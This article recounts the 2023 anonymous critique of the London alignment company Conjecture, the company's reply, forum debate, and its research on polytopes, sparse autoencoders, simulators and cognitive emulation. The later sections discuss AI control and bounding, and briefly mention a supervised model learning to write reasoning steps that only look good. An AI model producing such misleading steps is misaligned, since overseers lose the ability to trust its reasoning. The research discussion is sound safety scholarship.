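# Omega's 2023 critique of Conjecture's research and strategy

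## The critique, its authors and Conjecture's reply

Conjecture was a for-profit company in London that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In June 2023 two anonymous authors, writing as Omega, published a long critique of the company on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and whose donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. The critique was the second post in a series, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), after one on Redwood Research, a non-profit safety lab. Omega judged Conjecture's research to be poor and its plans unclear, and advised people to look for work elsewhere. Conjecture's executives called the draft a hit piece. Outside researchers were divided, and they argued about Omega's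 methods nearly as much as about Conjecture.

### Omega and the series

Omega described themselves as one technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and one non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They wrote that they wanted to sign their names but thought it professionally unwise, and they told a commenter that anonymity protected them against retaliation. They warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain, but did not say what they might gain.

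When a reader asked why the series existed, Omega explained that newcomers to AI safety tend to choose employers by prominence, as measured by funding, press coverage and volume of output. Criticism of the same organisations circulates in private conversations that junior people seldom hear, and Omega wanted to make some of it available to job-seekers.

The series covered organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. Omega reasoned that large organisations have more influence on the field and can spare staff to respond to criticism. In an introduction added in July 2023, they also argued that $10 million pays for 33 person-years of work, at a generous $300,000 per employee per year, which they considered enough for a track record to be meaningful. They left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, because others had already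 criticised both. Conjecture was right at the threshold, having raised roughly $10 million in 2022, and Omega knew of no later funding round.

### Conjecture in mid-2023

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021. Leahy, the chief executive, and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models (systems that learn to predict text, like the one behind ChatGPT) and released them for anyone to use. Alfour had run a cryptocurrency engineering firm with more than 30 staff. According to Omega's critique, Conjecture grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023, most of whom had joined during 2022. Venture capitalists and technology founders supplied most of Conjecture's funding.

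From March to November 2022, Conjecture's researchers worked largely on conceptual questions about language models and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. They then turned to cognitive emulation, a proposal to build AI systems that reason in human-like, understandable steps and whose abilities can be bounded in advance. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change. Conjecture's infohazard policy, which kept research secret when publishing it might speed up dangerous AI, determined what outsiders saw of either programme. The company also let MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train aspiring safety researchers, use its legal and financial set-up. Leahy often spoke to British policymakers and to journalists.

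### The case against Conjecture

Omega pointed out that it is much harder to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than whether a product sells. An outsider has to judge a group by indirect signs, such as what it has published, who leads it, who owns it and how it responds to criticism. The critique found problems with Conjecture in each of these areas.

Omega considered most of Conjecture's published research to be of low quality. It said the writers left assumptions unstated and did not say how confident they were or why, and that any evidence they gave looked cherry-picked. Omega put part of this down to inexperience. None of Conjecture's leaders had a track record comparable to that of Paul Christiano, who had made well-known contributions before he started the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group. But Omega did not think inexperience excused everything, because it judged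 that Redwood had done clearly better work with similar funding and a staff also made up mostly of people new to machine learning research.

Conjecture withheld the details of its new plan, cognitive emulation. A good plan might have outweighed a weak first year, but what the company had made public looked extremely ambitious to Omega. Several forum readers had asked for a concrete research path and received no answer. Omega urged the company to publish more or, if that was dangerous, to show the plan to a few trusted outside researchers.

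Omega could not see why a company without a proven direction had hired so many people. They argued that a small team can drop a failed idea quickly, while in a larger one management takes up time and people start to defend their pet projects. They also worried about Conjecture's investors, many of whom, as far as they knew, had little interest in alignment. Conjecture would therefore come under pressure to earn money, and many ways for an AI company to earn money involve making AI more capable. Omega feared that this would worsen race dynamics, the competition that pushes developers to move faster and take less care. They saw no clear plan for resisting this pressure, though they granted that Conjecture contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

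Outside scrutiny might have caught such problems early, but Omega reported that Conjecture's staff often met private criticism defensively, and noted that the company had published no peer-reviewed articles. Omega also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, alleging that he and the company had misrepresented themselves to funders and officials. They further alleged that he had contributed to race dynamics through EleutherAI, overstated a 2019 replication of OpenAI's GPT-2, and been inconsistent about releasing models. Some of these charges rest on sources who asked for confidentiality. Leahy had publicly admitted the 2019 errors.

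Omega drew four recommendations from all this:

- People should generally prefer most other AI safety organisations as employers. Omega named non-profits such as Redwood, the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and several academics.
- Conjecture should take care in its dealings with officials and funders, and represent its standing in the field accurately.
- Funders should give it nothing more until it had dealt with the main concerns. Effective altruist money in particular should depend on a governance structure at least on a par with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.
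- The community should consider how far it wanted to lend Conjecture legitimacy through career fairs, events and the two training programmes.

They added that they did not want anyone to shun the company, and that people should keep reading any of its research that they found worthwhile.

### Conjecture's reply

Omega sent Conjecture a draft before publication and printed the company's reply in full below the critique. Conjecture's executives called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to go through it line by line. They wrote that it contained inaccuracies, attacked strategies the company had since abandoned, and referred to private conversations in too little detail for them to respond in substance. They also objected that Omega had nothing good to say about Leahy and treated mistakes he had admitted as signs of low integrity. They agreed that the early research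 output had been weak and noted that they had already said so publicly.

The executives' most serious complaint was about where the critique's information came from. In August 2022 Conjecture had discussed its strategy in a Slack channel with the team of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and with about 15 regrantors, people the fund had authorised to recommend grants. The executives said that most of the critique drew on these discussions without disclosing it. They said that either someone had leaked the discussions or one of the critique's authors had taken part, and that both would be a breach of confidence. They offered to publish the whole exchange if the other participants agreed. They thought it sad that Conjecture had gained a reputation for being closed from a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone.

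The executives also believed that a disagreement over strategy had turned into an attack on their reputation. Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. It had opposed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, and it worried that the Alignment Research Center's tests had made the model look safer than it was. The executives suspected that complaints about Conjecture's "unilateral action" came from people in the San Francisco Bay Area who took their own consensus for granted. They also thought Omega had blamed the wrong party for the race. In their view, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, whatever investors demanded, and none of their leaders had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. They objected that Omega was sending job-seekers to those companies, though Omega had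 recommended only their alignment teams. The executives wrote that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Conjecture asked Omega to recast the post as a set of questions and repeated a standing offer of public debate. Omega declined to rewrite the post, and declined the debate for lack of time. Omega replied that over 90% of the post rested on public information and on its own views, formed in conversations with Conjecture and others in the field. It said Conjecture might have had in mind two details in the draft, one about Conjecture's original research priorities and one giving figures for its planned growth, and that both had been removed. The allegations about how Conjecture presented itself, Omega said, had come from another source. Omega also said that it shared many of Conjecture's worries about the big labs and that disagreements over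 the labs had played no part in the critique.

Neither account establishes where the material came from. The 90% figure combines the public record with private impressions, so it doesn't show how much a reader could verify, and Omega did not explain how they learned the two deleted details. The executives did not list the inaccuracies or the confidential passages. Most of the published text discusses public posts, releases and interviews, so the claim that "most of the content" came from the August talks is hard to sustain, at least for the version readers saw.

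### What a reader can check

Anyone could look up Conjecture's posts, its infohazard policy, its retrospective on its own mistakes, its investors and the size of its staff. Competent readers could also judge the quality of the posts for themselves, without trusting Omega. JWS, a commenter who thought Omega were acting in good faith, complained under the critique that the evidence for low quality was sometimes just a statement that Omega believed it.

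Other claims depend on people outsiders cannot question. They include the reports of what Conjecture told investors and officials, the suggestion that its outreach was losing it goodwill with policymakers, and the accounts of defensiveness in private. Since the writers, the sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, JWS could hardly judge these claims. Omega said that the secrecy frustrated them too, that they believed their sources had high integrity, and that anyone thinking of working with Conjecture should speak to people they trusted. Omega's sources contradicted what current and former staff had told another commenter about investors. Omega allowed that Conjecture might have been more open with some investors than with others.

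Omega wrote that Conjecture presented its people to government as experts with stature in the field, "when in reality they are not". A reader on LessWrong, a related forum where the critique also appeared, asked what that meant. Omega replied that they ranked Conjecture below other groups primarily because they thought its research was poor. So even if a confidential source was right about what Conjecture told officials, the charge of misrepresentation depends on Omega's opinion of the research, which readers were already disputing.

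Commenters disagreed about what Conjecture was like as a workplace. One had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked there or considered it, none of them positive. An employee replied that the job was enjoyable and that six out of six colleagues agreed, and someone who had recently left recommended the company. Neither sample is strong evidence, because people who left unhappy have more reason to talk to outsiders, while employees who like the job have more reason to stay.

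Omega's anonymity drew criticism. One forum user demanded that Omega disclose their funding and affiliations, apparently opening a throwaway account to do so. A reader remarked that this supported Omega's reasons for staying anonymous.

### The edits of 14 to 16 June 2023

Omega revised the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum over three days and marked the edits in footnotes, while the LessWrong copy keeps the earlier wording. On 14 June they reworded their standard for judging the research and added that they were generally excited by hits-based research, a strategy that accepts many failures for a small chance of a very valuable result. They also listed the unanswered questions about cognitive emulation. On 15 June they softened the advice on jobs, urged readers to check the confidential claims with others, and gave an example of the governance structure they had in mind. On 16 June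 they added a subsection on the team's thin track record.

The advice on jobs changed most. Omega had first headed it "We would advise against working at Conjecture" and said it was plausible that the company would end up doing more harm than good. The revised text drops that remark and generally recommends most other safety organisations over Conjecture. It adds that Conjecture might be the best choice for the few people who are excited by cognitive emulation, can work with little mentoring, and are confident of withstanding any internal push towards capabilities work.

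Some edits softened the post, but at least one made it harsher. Omega originally rated Conjecture's combined output as at best equal to a workshop paper, a modest kind of academic publication. After rewording the passage "for clarity", they rated it below a workshop paper.

Conjecture's reply poses a similar difficulty for readers, because the executives were responding to a draft that the public never saw. They objected that Omega had no positive comments on Leahy. The published post credits him with drive, a willingness to change his mind on safety, and valuable public advocacy. Omega had also made that section's tone more neutral in response to the complaint.

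### Does advice against an employer need stronger evidence?

Omega's recommendations seemed to the non-technical author to have provoked people more than the findings did. Writing as Omega shortly afterwards, this author said that the reception had been much more critical than expected, and that the reviewers of the draft had shared background knowledge that forum readers lacked. At one count the post had 113 net points from 80 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, and 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. Some of the objectors had no wish to defend Conjecture. In a thread under *Omega's Shortform*, a page of Omega's brief notes, one of them, Oli, offered to help with future posts. He disagreed strongly with the critiques of both Redwood and Conjecture, but was also considering a post about his own substantial concerns about Conjecture.

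The fullest argument over the recommendations took place in the comments on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. It began with a reader named Marius, who had his own doubts about cognitive emulation. He wrote that telling alignment researchers not to join an organisation requires an extremely high bar of evidence, because outsiders lack context and an inexperienced job-seeker might read the post and not apply.

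Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he had given individuals advice of this kind on less evidence than Omega had collected. Marius had done so too, but had always considered the person's circumstances. He argued that a public post reaches many more people who know much less, so its author has a higher burden of proof.

Shah argued that nobody would call it irresponsible to recommend Conjecture publicly as a great place doing great work, even without giving details. The burden on favourable advice is therefore close to zero, and he questioned why unfavourable advice should carry a heavier one. He could see two reasons for favouring recommendations: people seldom start things, so encouragement is useful, and praise keeps a community motivated. But he thought a difference in incentives mattered more. An organisation always has reason to recruit, while a critic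 usually has reason to keep quiet. The organisation will also point out errors in the case against it, but nobody will take the same trouble over errors in the case for it. He concluded that if readers are to hear both sides, the burden on criticism should if anything be lower. Shah would have preferred a higher standard for recommendations, but given the existing one he wanted the bar for warnings well below the level that Omega's post had met.

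Marius came to accept that warnings should not face a higher burden than endorsements. He no longer thought Omega's advice was unjustified, but thought it needed different wording. He still held that both kinds of advice should carry caveats wherever they would matter to the audience. The edit of 15 June partly addressed this point.

Shah's point about errors is persuasive in general but only partly fits this case, because it assumes that the criticised organisation will correct the record, and Conjecture chose not to go through the post line by line. Other readers could correct claims about published research, and some did. But neither they nor Conjecture could correct allegations whose details Omega withheld, so the argument for a low bar is much weaker for those allegations.

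## Was Conjecture's early research weak?

Conjecture's research was mostly weak for the first eight months, and the company's leaders said so before Omega did. But Omega never assessed the research that became the company's most influential, a short report on sparse autoencoders from December 2022. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists three original research directions: new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability methods that could scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Omega judged this programme mainly by two posts, on polytopes and on simulators, and by the infohazard policy. Omega chose these because Conjecture's leaders had been excited about them in the third quarter of 2022.

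### The polytope lens

To explain a neural network, researchers first have to decide which parts of it to describe. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) showed a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look instead for directions, which are fixed mixtures of neurons that each stand for one feature. Black and colleagues thought that directions also leave out what happens when a neuron switches on or off.

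A tiny network shows the problem. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two neurons of the ReLU type, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)
- output = 2h₁ + h₂

Each neuron switches between off and on at a straight line. The two lines divide the plane of possible inputs into four regions, and within each region the whole network is one linear formula plus a constant.

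| Neurons that are on | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | x ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 1 | 0 |
| h₁ only | x > 0 and x + y ≤ 1 | 2x |
| h₂ only | x ≤ 0 and x + y > 1 | x + y − 1 |
| both | x > 0 and x + y > 1 | 3x + y − 1 |

These regions are the polytopes. The input (0.4, 0.4) gives an output of 0.8. Doubling it to (0.8, 0.8) keeps the direction but switches on the second neuron, so the output is 2.2 instead of 1.6. In a real network, such scaling can change the meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up the internal activity from a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

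The number of regions grows exponentially as neurons are added. Black and colleagues gave each region a code of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Neighbouring regions differ in a single digit, so they usually apply similar formulas. The paper's proposal was that a feature might be a group of neighbouring regions, and it tested three predictions:

1. Small regions should have a single meaning even where neurons have several. Black and colleagues grouped similar activity in an image classifier and in GPT-2, and found that most groups did have one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. But the directions they extracted for comparison mostly had one meaning too, so this test gave little reason to prefer regions.
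2. Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held. The difference was small but statistically significant, it grew in later layers, and it did not appear in an untrained network.
3. If scaling the activity changes the classifier's answer, it should do so where boundaries are dense. This held only in part. Boundaries were dense when the activity shrank towards zero, but the answer also changed often as the activity grew, where boundaries were sparse.

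Omega's complaint about unclear hypotheses and unstated confidence does not fit this paper well. Black and colleagues stated their predictions, used an untrained network as a control, and reported that one prediction partly failed. They also said they weren't sure the gains were worth the extra complexity. They chose the image groups they displayed at random from those with enough images. Their evidence on whether a group had one meaning is weaker, since they judged that by looking at the examples.

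### Singular values and sparse autoencoders

In late 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied a standard tool of linear algebra, singular value decomposition, to the weights of a language model. A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. The decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the direction v is present in the input, multiplies that by a strength σ, and writes the result along the direction u. Millidge and Black used the model's own output layer to translate such directions into words, and many of the word lists had a recognisable theme. The method takes little compute because it needs only the weights and no data. However, people can easily see a theme in a list of words, so the lists alone are only suggestive evidence that the model uses these directions.

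Soon afterwards Millidge, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun wrote Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They started from work at Anthropic suggesting that networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features can overlap, which is called superposition, because only a few are active at once. The researchers wanted to recover the separate features. In an example from *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, success would let a researcher say that a model wrote "prince" because its activity combined features for royal, male and young.

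A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activity x, computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), and tries to rebuild x as Dc. The columns of D are the candidate features, and c records how active each one is. Training minimises

‖x − Dc‖² + α‖c‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total activity in c, which pushes most of its entries to zero.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team made artificial data with known features. They used random directions as the true features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some more likely to occur together. After training, they found the learned feature most similar to each true one and averaged the similarities.

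The autoencoders recovered almost all the true features across a nearly tenfold range of α, even with up to eight times as many candidate features as true ones. The result slightly surprised the team, because an autoencoder might have rebuilt the data well from the wrong features. The team also acknowledged that mathematicians had already proved a related result.

The results on a small real language model were much weaker. With no true features to check against, the team relied on indirect signs, such as whether autoencoders of different sizes gave matching results. Often they did not, and the other signs also differed from those in the artificial data. The team wrote that they could not be sure they had found the right settings, and warned that the method might cost more than training the largest models. They called the results preliminary and said they were publishing early so that others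 could build on them.

### The simulator framing

The simulators post came from janus, a pseudonym shared by two people then at Conjecture. It argued that a model trained only to predict text learns to imitate the processes that produce text, including people. It called the model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a hero in a story. A model that predicts the story well will also supply the hero's enemies, which is bad for the hero, so the model evidently does not share the hero's goals. By the same argument, a model could simulate characters with any goals. Which characters a model produces then matters for safety, as does whether further training turns the model into an agent with its own goals.

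Omega found the framing helpful overall, especially for newcomers, but not very new, since most people working on language models seemed to be thinking along similar lines. Omega objected more to bold claims made without rigorous argument or experiments. The example given was a claim that a model playing a superintelligent AI would itself be superintelligent. A LessWrong commenter replied that this claim appears nowhere in the post.

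Readers disagreed about the post's value. One called it the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Another, who knew some of Conjecture's founders from EleutherAI, wrote that the core idea dated from 2021 or earlier and still lacked technical quality after another year of work. This commenter put the polytope post among the few that had met expectations, which suggests that even frustrated readers did not all share Omega's low opinion of both posts.

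### What Conjecture had already conceded

Conjecture's leaders had published an assessment of their own work in November 2022, seven months before the critique. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, wrote that most of their efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment. They called the current practical usefulness of the polytope work "negligible", because it did not let researchers do anything new. They had spent months on the simulators post, which experienced researchers did not find helpful. Their philosophical work had mostly pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it, and Refine, their incubator for independent researchers, had not produced the radically different research agendas they wanted.

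These are large concessions, but the leaders were measuring themselves against the high standard of solving alignment quickly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, broadly agreed in the comments that Conjecture had not reached the core of the problem, and praised the leaders' candour. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, told them they had turned out better than he had expected with 87% probability.

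Conjecture and Omega drew opposite lessons about writing. Leahy and colleagues believed they had spent too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders, and promised to publish faster even if some of it was "stupid". Omega found many of the posts hard to understand and wanted a higher bar for publication. They recommended internal peer review, a reproducibility checklist and at least one paper of conference standard, since Conjecture had no peer-reviewed articles.

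Omega seems too harsh in judging that all of Conjecture's research combined fell short of a workshop paper. Workshops exist partly for unfinished work, and the polytope paper alone has explicit predictions, a control and a partly negative result. Omega's complaint that Conjecture rarely followed up its observations is fairer, at least for its published work.

### Can anyone judge hits-based research by its early output?

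Marius, the commenter who had argued with Rohin Shah over job advice, also gave the main defence of the research. He said Conjecture had been unhappy with the speed of the polytope project and switched to sprints of about two weeks. After each sprint, the team wrote up its findings and moved on unless the results looked promising. He thought it unfair to judge these reports by conference standards, which the team had never aimed to meet. Because early failures are part of a hits-based strategy, he wanted critics to judge the process. He warned that researchers would otherwise retreat to small, safe projects.

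Shah asked how funders should decide, since anyone can say they are pursuing hits. He wanted positive reasons to expect a future hit from this team. Omega added that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone, and asked Marius when he would start to expect results.

Marius compared Conjecture to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He said a cynic could say that ARC's theory team had produced only some nice framings, but he believed in it because its process made sense. Omega replied that ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, was clearer and deeper than the simulators post. They also trusted Paul Christiano's record, and said that, person for person, they would prefer ARC even if Conjecture copied its methods exactly.

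They then disagreed about team size. Omega counted three people at ARC and called Conjecture ten times as large. Marius believed that only about eight people had worked on Conjecture's public research, some of them part-time, which made Conjecture two to four times as large. Conjecture's known headcount of 22 gives a ratio of about seven, and eight researchers against three gives just under three. The headcount ratio is more useful to a funder, who pays for all the staff. Marius's figure is better for judging the researchers, because by Omega's own estimate a third of the staff were building products.

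The $10 million that Omega cited also overstates what the early research cost, because it was the amount Conjecture had raised in 2022. At $300,000 per person-year, a rate Omega had called generous, eight people cost about $1.6 million over eight months. Even 22 people for the whole period, more than Conjecture actually had, would have cost $4.4 million. Neither figure includes computing costs.

Marius's strongest evidence was that independent researchers he knew had changed direction because of the posts on singular values and sparse autoencoders. He ranked these posts below causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing an explanation of a network by swapping out whatever activity the explanation treats as irrelevant, but pointed out that causal scrubbing had taken more than two weeks' work by about three people. Omega welcomed the news about the researchers but rejected the comparison,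 arguing that a fair account has to include the resources spent on failed sprints. They considered Conjecture's leading posts less novel and rigorous than both causal scrubbing and Redwood's study of how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence.

Omega judged the research by the right standard, because a strategy that expects many failures needs successes valuable enough to make up for them. So the case for Conjecture depends on how valuable its best success was.

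### What became of the work

Outsiders had begun to confirm the sparse autoencoder result before Omega published. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, posted ten days earlier, reproduced the experiments on artificial data and mentioned two further replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. It included new code because Conjecture's was proprietary, which supports Omega's advice on reproducibility. The original team, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, had also followed up the weak language-model results. *Minor sparse coding update* repeated the comparison between language-model and artificial data, using a far smaller model and artificial data with eight times as many features as dimensions. The two sets of results now looked much more alike.

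Larger tests came later in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a project that Sharkey supervised, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found that the learned features were on average easier to interpret than neurons or the features that other methods produced. They presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ICLR, another leading conference, published it with the authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). So the idea passed peer review, but only after others had run the language model experiments that the first report lacked.

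Anthropic published its own study that autumn, which split the activity of 512 neurons into up to 131,000 features, and in 2024 applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Conjecture's share of the credit for this is less clear. An Anthropic researcher had commented under the 2022 report that the company was already working on very similar things, and Anthropic later described the two efforts as independent. In a review posted under Conjecture's report, Sharkey estimated that the report had brought progress forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. He thought this partly vindicated the policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, whose benefits take time to show. He also regretted some details, including a rough figure for the number of features in the language model, which many readers had taken too seriously.

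Four months at most is a good result for a few weeks' work by three people. The report also became a standard reference. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, cites it first when introducing the method in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*. Goodfire used such features to change the output of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with little loss of performance.

It is still unclear whether the method finds what a network has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with autoencoders trained on models whose weights were random. The usual quality scores were broadly similar. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score cannot by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Good reconstruction can also mislead, because an autoencoder of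 unlimited width could give every input its own feature and explain nothing. In his review, Sharkey had suspected that the features were too fine-grained and noted that they do not explain how features interact. These problems do not overturn the 2022 result on artificial data, but they make the method's popularity poor evidence of its reliability.

Researchers outside Conjecture also took up the simulator framing, though it had been tested even less. Bereska and Gavves, two academics in Amsterdam, credited janus for the idea of simulacra and for the argument that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal. Their position paper adopts the framing and proposes research on it, but includes no experiments that could show it to be right. The polytope paper had the most careful tests of the three, but its authors could find no practical use for it.

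Omega was largely right about the usefulness of Conjecture's early work but too severe about its rigour. Their method of judging the work was limited, because the posts that Conjecture's leaders were proudest of in mid-2022 came from slow projects those leaders later regretted. The sprints that replaced those projects soon produced a hit, as one would expect from Marius's argument about process. But a hits-based strategy also requires an organisation to recognise its hits and pursue them. Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation instead, while former staff and other laboratories developed sparse autoencoders further.

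## Could cognitive emulation work, and could outsiders judge it?

Conjecture gave up most of its interpretability work for cognitive emulation, which rests on the idea of breaking a job into steps that people can check. This works well for small jobs, but it is much less clear that anyone could use it to build powerful AI with known limits, and Conjecture published no system or experiment that would help settle the question. Omega's complaint that outsiders could not judge the plan was fair in June 2023, and much of it still held after Conjecture published a long roadmap in December 2024.

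### The proposal of February 2023

Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its main safety proposal in February 2023. It used the word "Magic" for computation that nobody understands. Most modern machine learning is Magical, and so is a lot of human intuition. AI developers usually give their systems new abilities by adding Magic, which means training a larger network and then finding out what it can do. Conjecture's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose users were still discovering new abilities long after its release. A developer who works this way cannot tell when the next model will pass from harmless to dangerous.

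Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic, or opaque computation, as possible and to keep track of where it was used. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to bypass this protection must mark that code "unsafe", so anyone hunting for such an error knows where to look first. Conjecture wanted developers to mark opaque computation in the same way.

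Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation to produce a system that people could understand directly. The system could run on neural networks or ordinary code, as long as it reached its results by the steps a person would take and did nothing unaccounted for in the background. This differs from the "ems" that people in the field had long discussed, which are simulations of a particular person's brain. Someone who trusts an em trusts the copying process, because the computation inside remains a black box.

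Conjecture did not promise that such a system would share human values. It aimed for a boundable system, one about which people can say beforehand what it will not be able to do. The company thought this far simpler than building an aligned AI, and a useful step towards one. Its safety argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers who understand a system's parts, and know where the Magic is, can predict the limits of what the system can do.
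2. They can then keep it to roughly human abilities. People know from long experience how human thinking goes wrong, and laws and institutions assume abilities of about that level.
3. Like a human worker, the system can take on many different tasks. Conjecture expected that developers could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires.
4. People can use such systems to speed up alignment research before anyone deploys an AI they cannot control.

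Under Conjecture's test for the second step, these systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without much change in how the arrangement behaves. The company conceded that its approach was slower than the usual one and did not protect against malicious or careless users. It took no credit for the ideas, and named Paul Christiano and the research group Ought among those who had proposed similar ones.

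Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave a more practical description in July, a month after Omega's critique. The company said it would train language models for specific tasks, use them sparingly, and keep a person involved. It rejected unlimited scaling, autonomous agents, large black boxes, and end-to-end training, in which an automatic process shapes a system's whole behaviour and nobody designs the steps in between.

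### A research task done in two ways

To take an example that is not Conjecture's, suppose a health service wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 70.

The staff could give the question to a single end-to-end model with internet access. The model chooses what to search for, which studies to use and when to stop, and then writes a report. It may also write out its reasoning, but the staff can't be sure that this reasoning produced the answer. They can check the report afterwards, but they can't predict which websites the model will contact or what code it will run.

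Alternatively, the staff could write a program that calls a language model for two of its five steps.

| Step | Who or what does it | What the staff fix in advance | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ordinary code | One database, approved search terms, at most 200 abstracts | Nothing |
| Select | Language model, one abstract at a time | The answer must be "yes" or "no"; staff check a sample | Why the model rejects a study |
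| Extract | Language model | The model must give a number and the sentence it came from; code checks that the sentence is in the paper | Whether it is the right number |
| Combine | Ordinary code | The formula for the average | Nothing |
| Conclude | A person | Who signs the report | The person's own intuition |

This program cannot send messages or visit other sites, because no step gives it the means. In the selection step, the model can affect the result only through 200 yes-or-no answers. The staff can state these limits before running the program.

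But the limits only restrict what the model can affect, and its judgement is as opaque as before. It could reject trials that went badly for the drug. If it wrongly rejected 5 of the 200 abstracts, a random check of 20 would miss all five about 59% of the time.

The task also suits the method unusually well because medical researchers have already written down how to review trials. Nobody has a comparable procedure for inventing a drug or solving alignment. A programmer could add a step that asks the model for a promising hypothesis, but then most of the thinking would happen inside that one call. So before cognitive emulation can speed up alignment research, people have to turn much more of that kind of thinking into explicit steps.

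### The change of direction

Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, traced the first ideas for the new direction to the late summer of 2022 and described it as the way out of many months of dead ends. He now wanted to concentrate on control, which he defined as knowing what a system can do and having it do exactly what it is told. He considered this a more manageable part of alignment, a problem nobody knew how to solve. He also wrote that the company had needed another year after early 2023 to be sure of its direction, so by his account it was still unsure when Omega wrote the critique.

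The two people behind janus left in late 2022, and Lee Sharkey was among the interpretability researchers who left after the change. Omega gave the order of events but not the reasons for the departures, so they don't show that these researchers thought the plan was bad. Conjecture still lost expertise it needed, since any system of this kind would contain some opaque networks.

The new plan reminded Omega of process-based supervision, which trains a model by judging the steps of its work as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Both aim for sound reasoning as well as correct results. But process-based supervision can leave one large network doing the whole task, and that network may learn to write steps that only look good. Cognitive emulation would split up the task and use ordinary code to enforce the order of the steps. In the drug example, the model cannot skip the check on the sentences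 it quotes.

### Omega's objection and the infohazard policy

Omega objected that the plan was extremely ambitious and that its details were secret. Difficulty alone is not a strong objection, because nobody had an easy plan for alignment. But the harder a project looks, the more a reader needs to know how the company means to carry it out, so the secrecy made the objection serious. When Conjecture's executives complained that the critique did not engage with their current direction, Omega answered that there was little public information to engage with. This was true, since the February proposal contained no design, experiment or schedule.

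Conjecture said it was holding back technical details because most other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible. This makes sense if the methods would make anyone's language models more useful. But Conjecture also described its approach as slower, and did not explain what a competitor trying to move fast would gain from it.

Leahy had published the infohazard policy in July 2022, before the new plan, hoping others would adopt something similar. According to Conjecture, many supported it in conversation, but no other organisation publicly committed to one like it. The policy kept projects separate, so employees might not know the details of a colleague's work, or even that it existed. Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything.

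Omega thought these rules were stricter than they would recommend, and compared them to the secrecy of hedge funds and classified research. They worried that only Leahy could see the whole company, which would make it hard for employees to challenge the strategy or notice if their work was adding to the danger. Omega were unsure how serious this was in practice. They also believed that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the policy, so they hesitated to count on it surviving commercial pressure.

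Conjecture could have followed Omega's advice to show the plan to a few trusted researchers, since it already used some outside reviewers. It thanked them in the February proposal but did not say whether they had seen anything beyond the post. The August 2022 strategy talks, which the executives had called an unusually deep audit, could not have served as a review of the plan, because by Leahy's dating the first ideas for cognitive emulation were only just forming then.

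Through private review, funders and job-seekers could have learned whether Conjecture had a detailed plan, with little risk of helping competitors. The public still could not have judged the plan itself. Readers would have had to trust the reviewers, much as Omega asked them to trust confidential sources.

### What other readers asked

Three readers discussed the proposal for a few hours and published a list of questions. They asked what the building blocks were, what an experiment would look like, and how Conjecture intended to reduce Magic. They considered reducing Magic the central part of the plan and the least explained.

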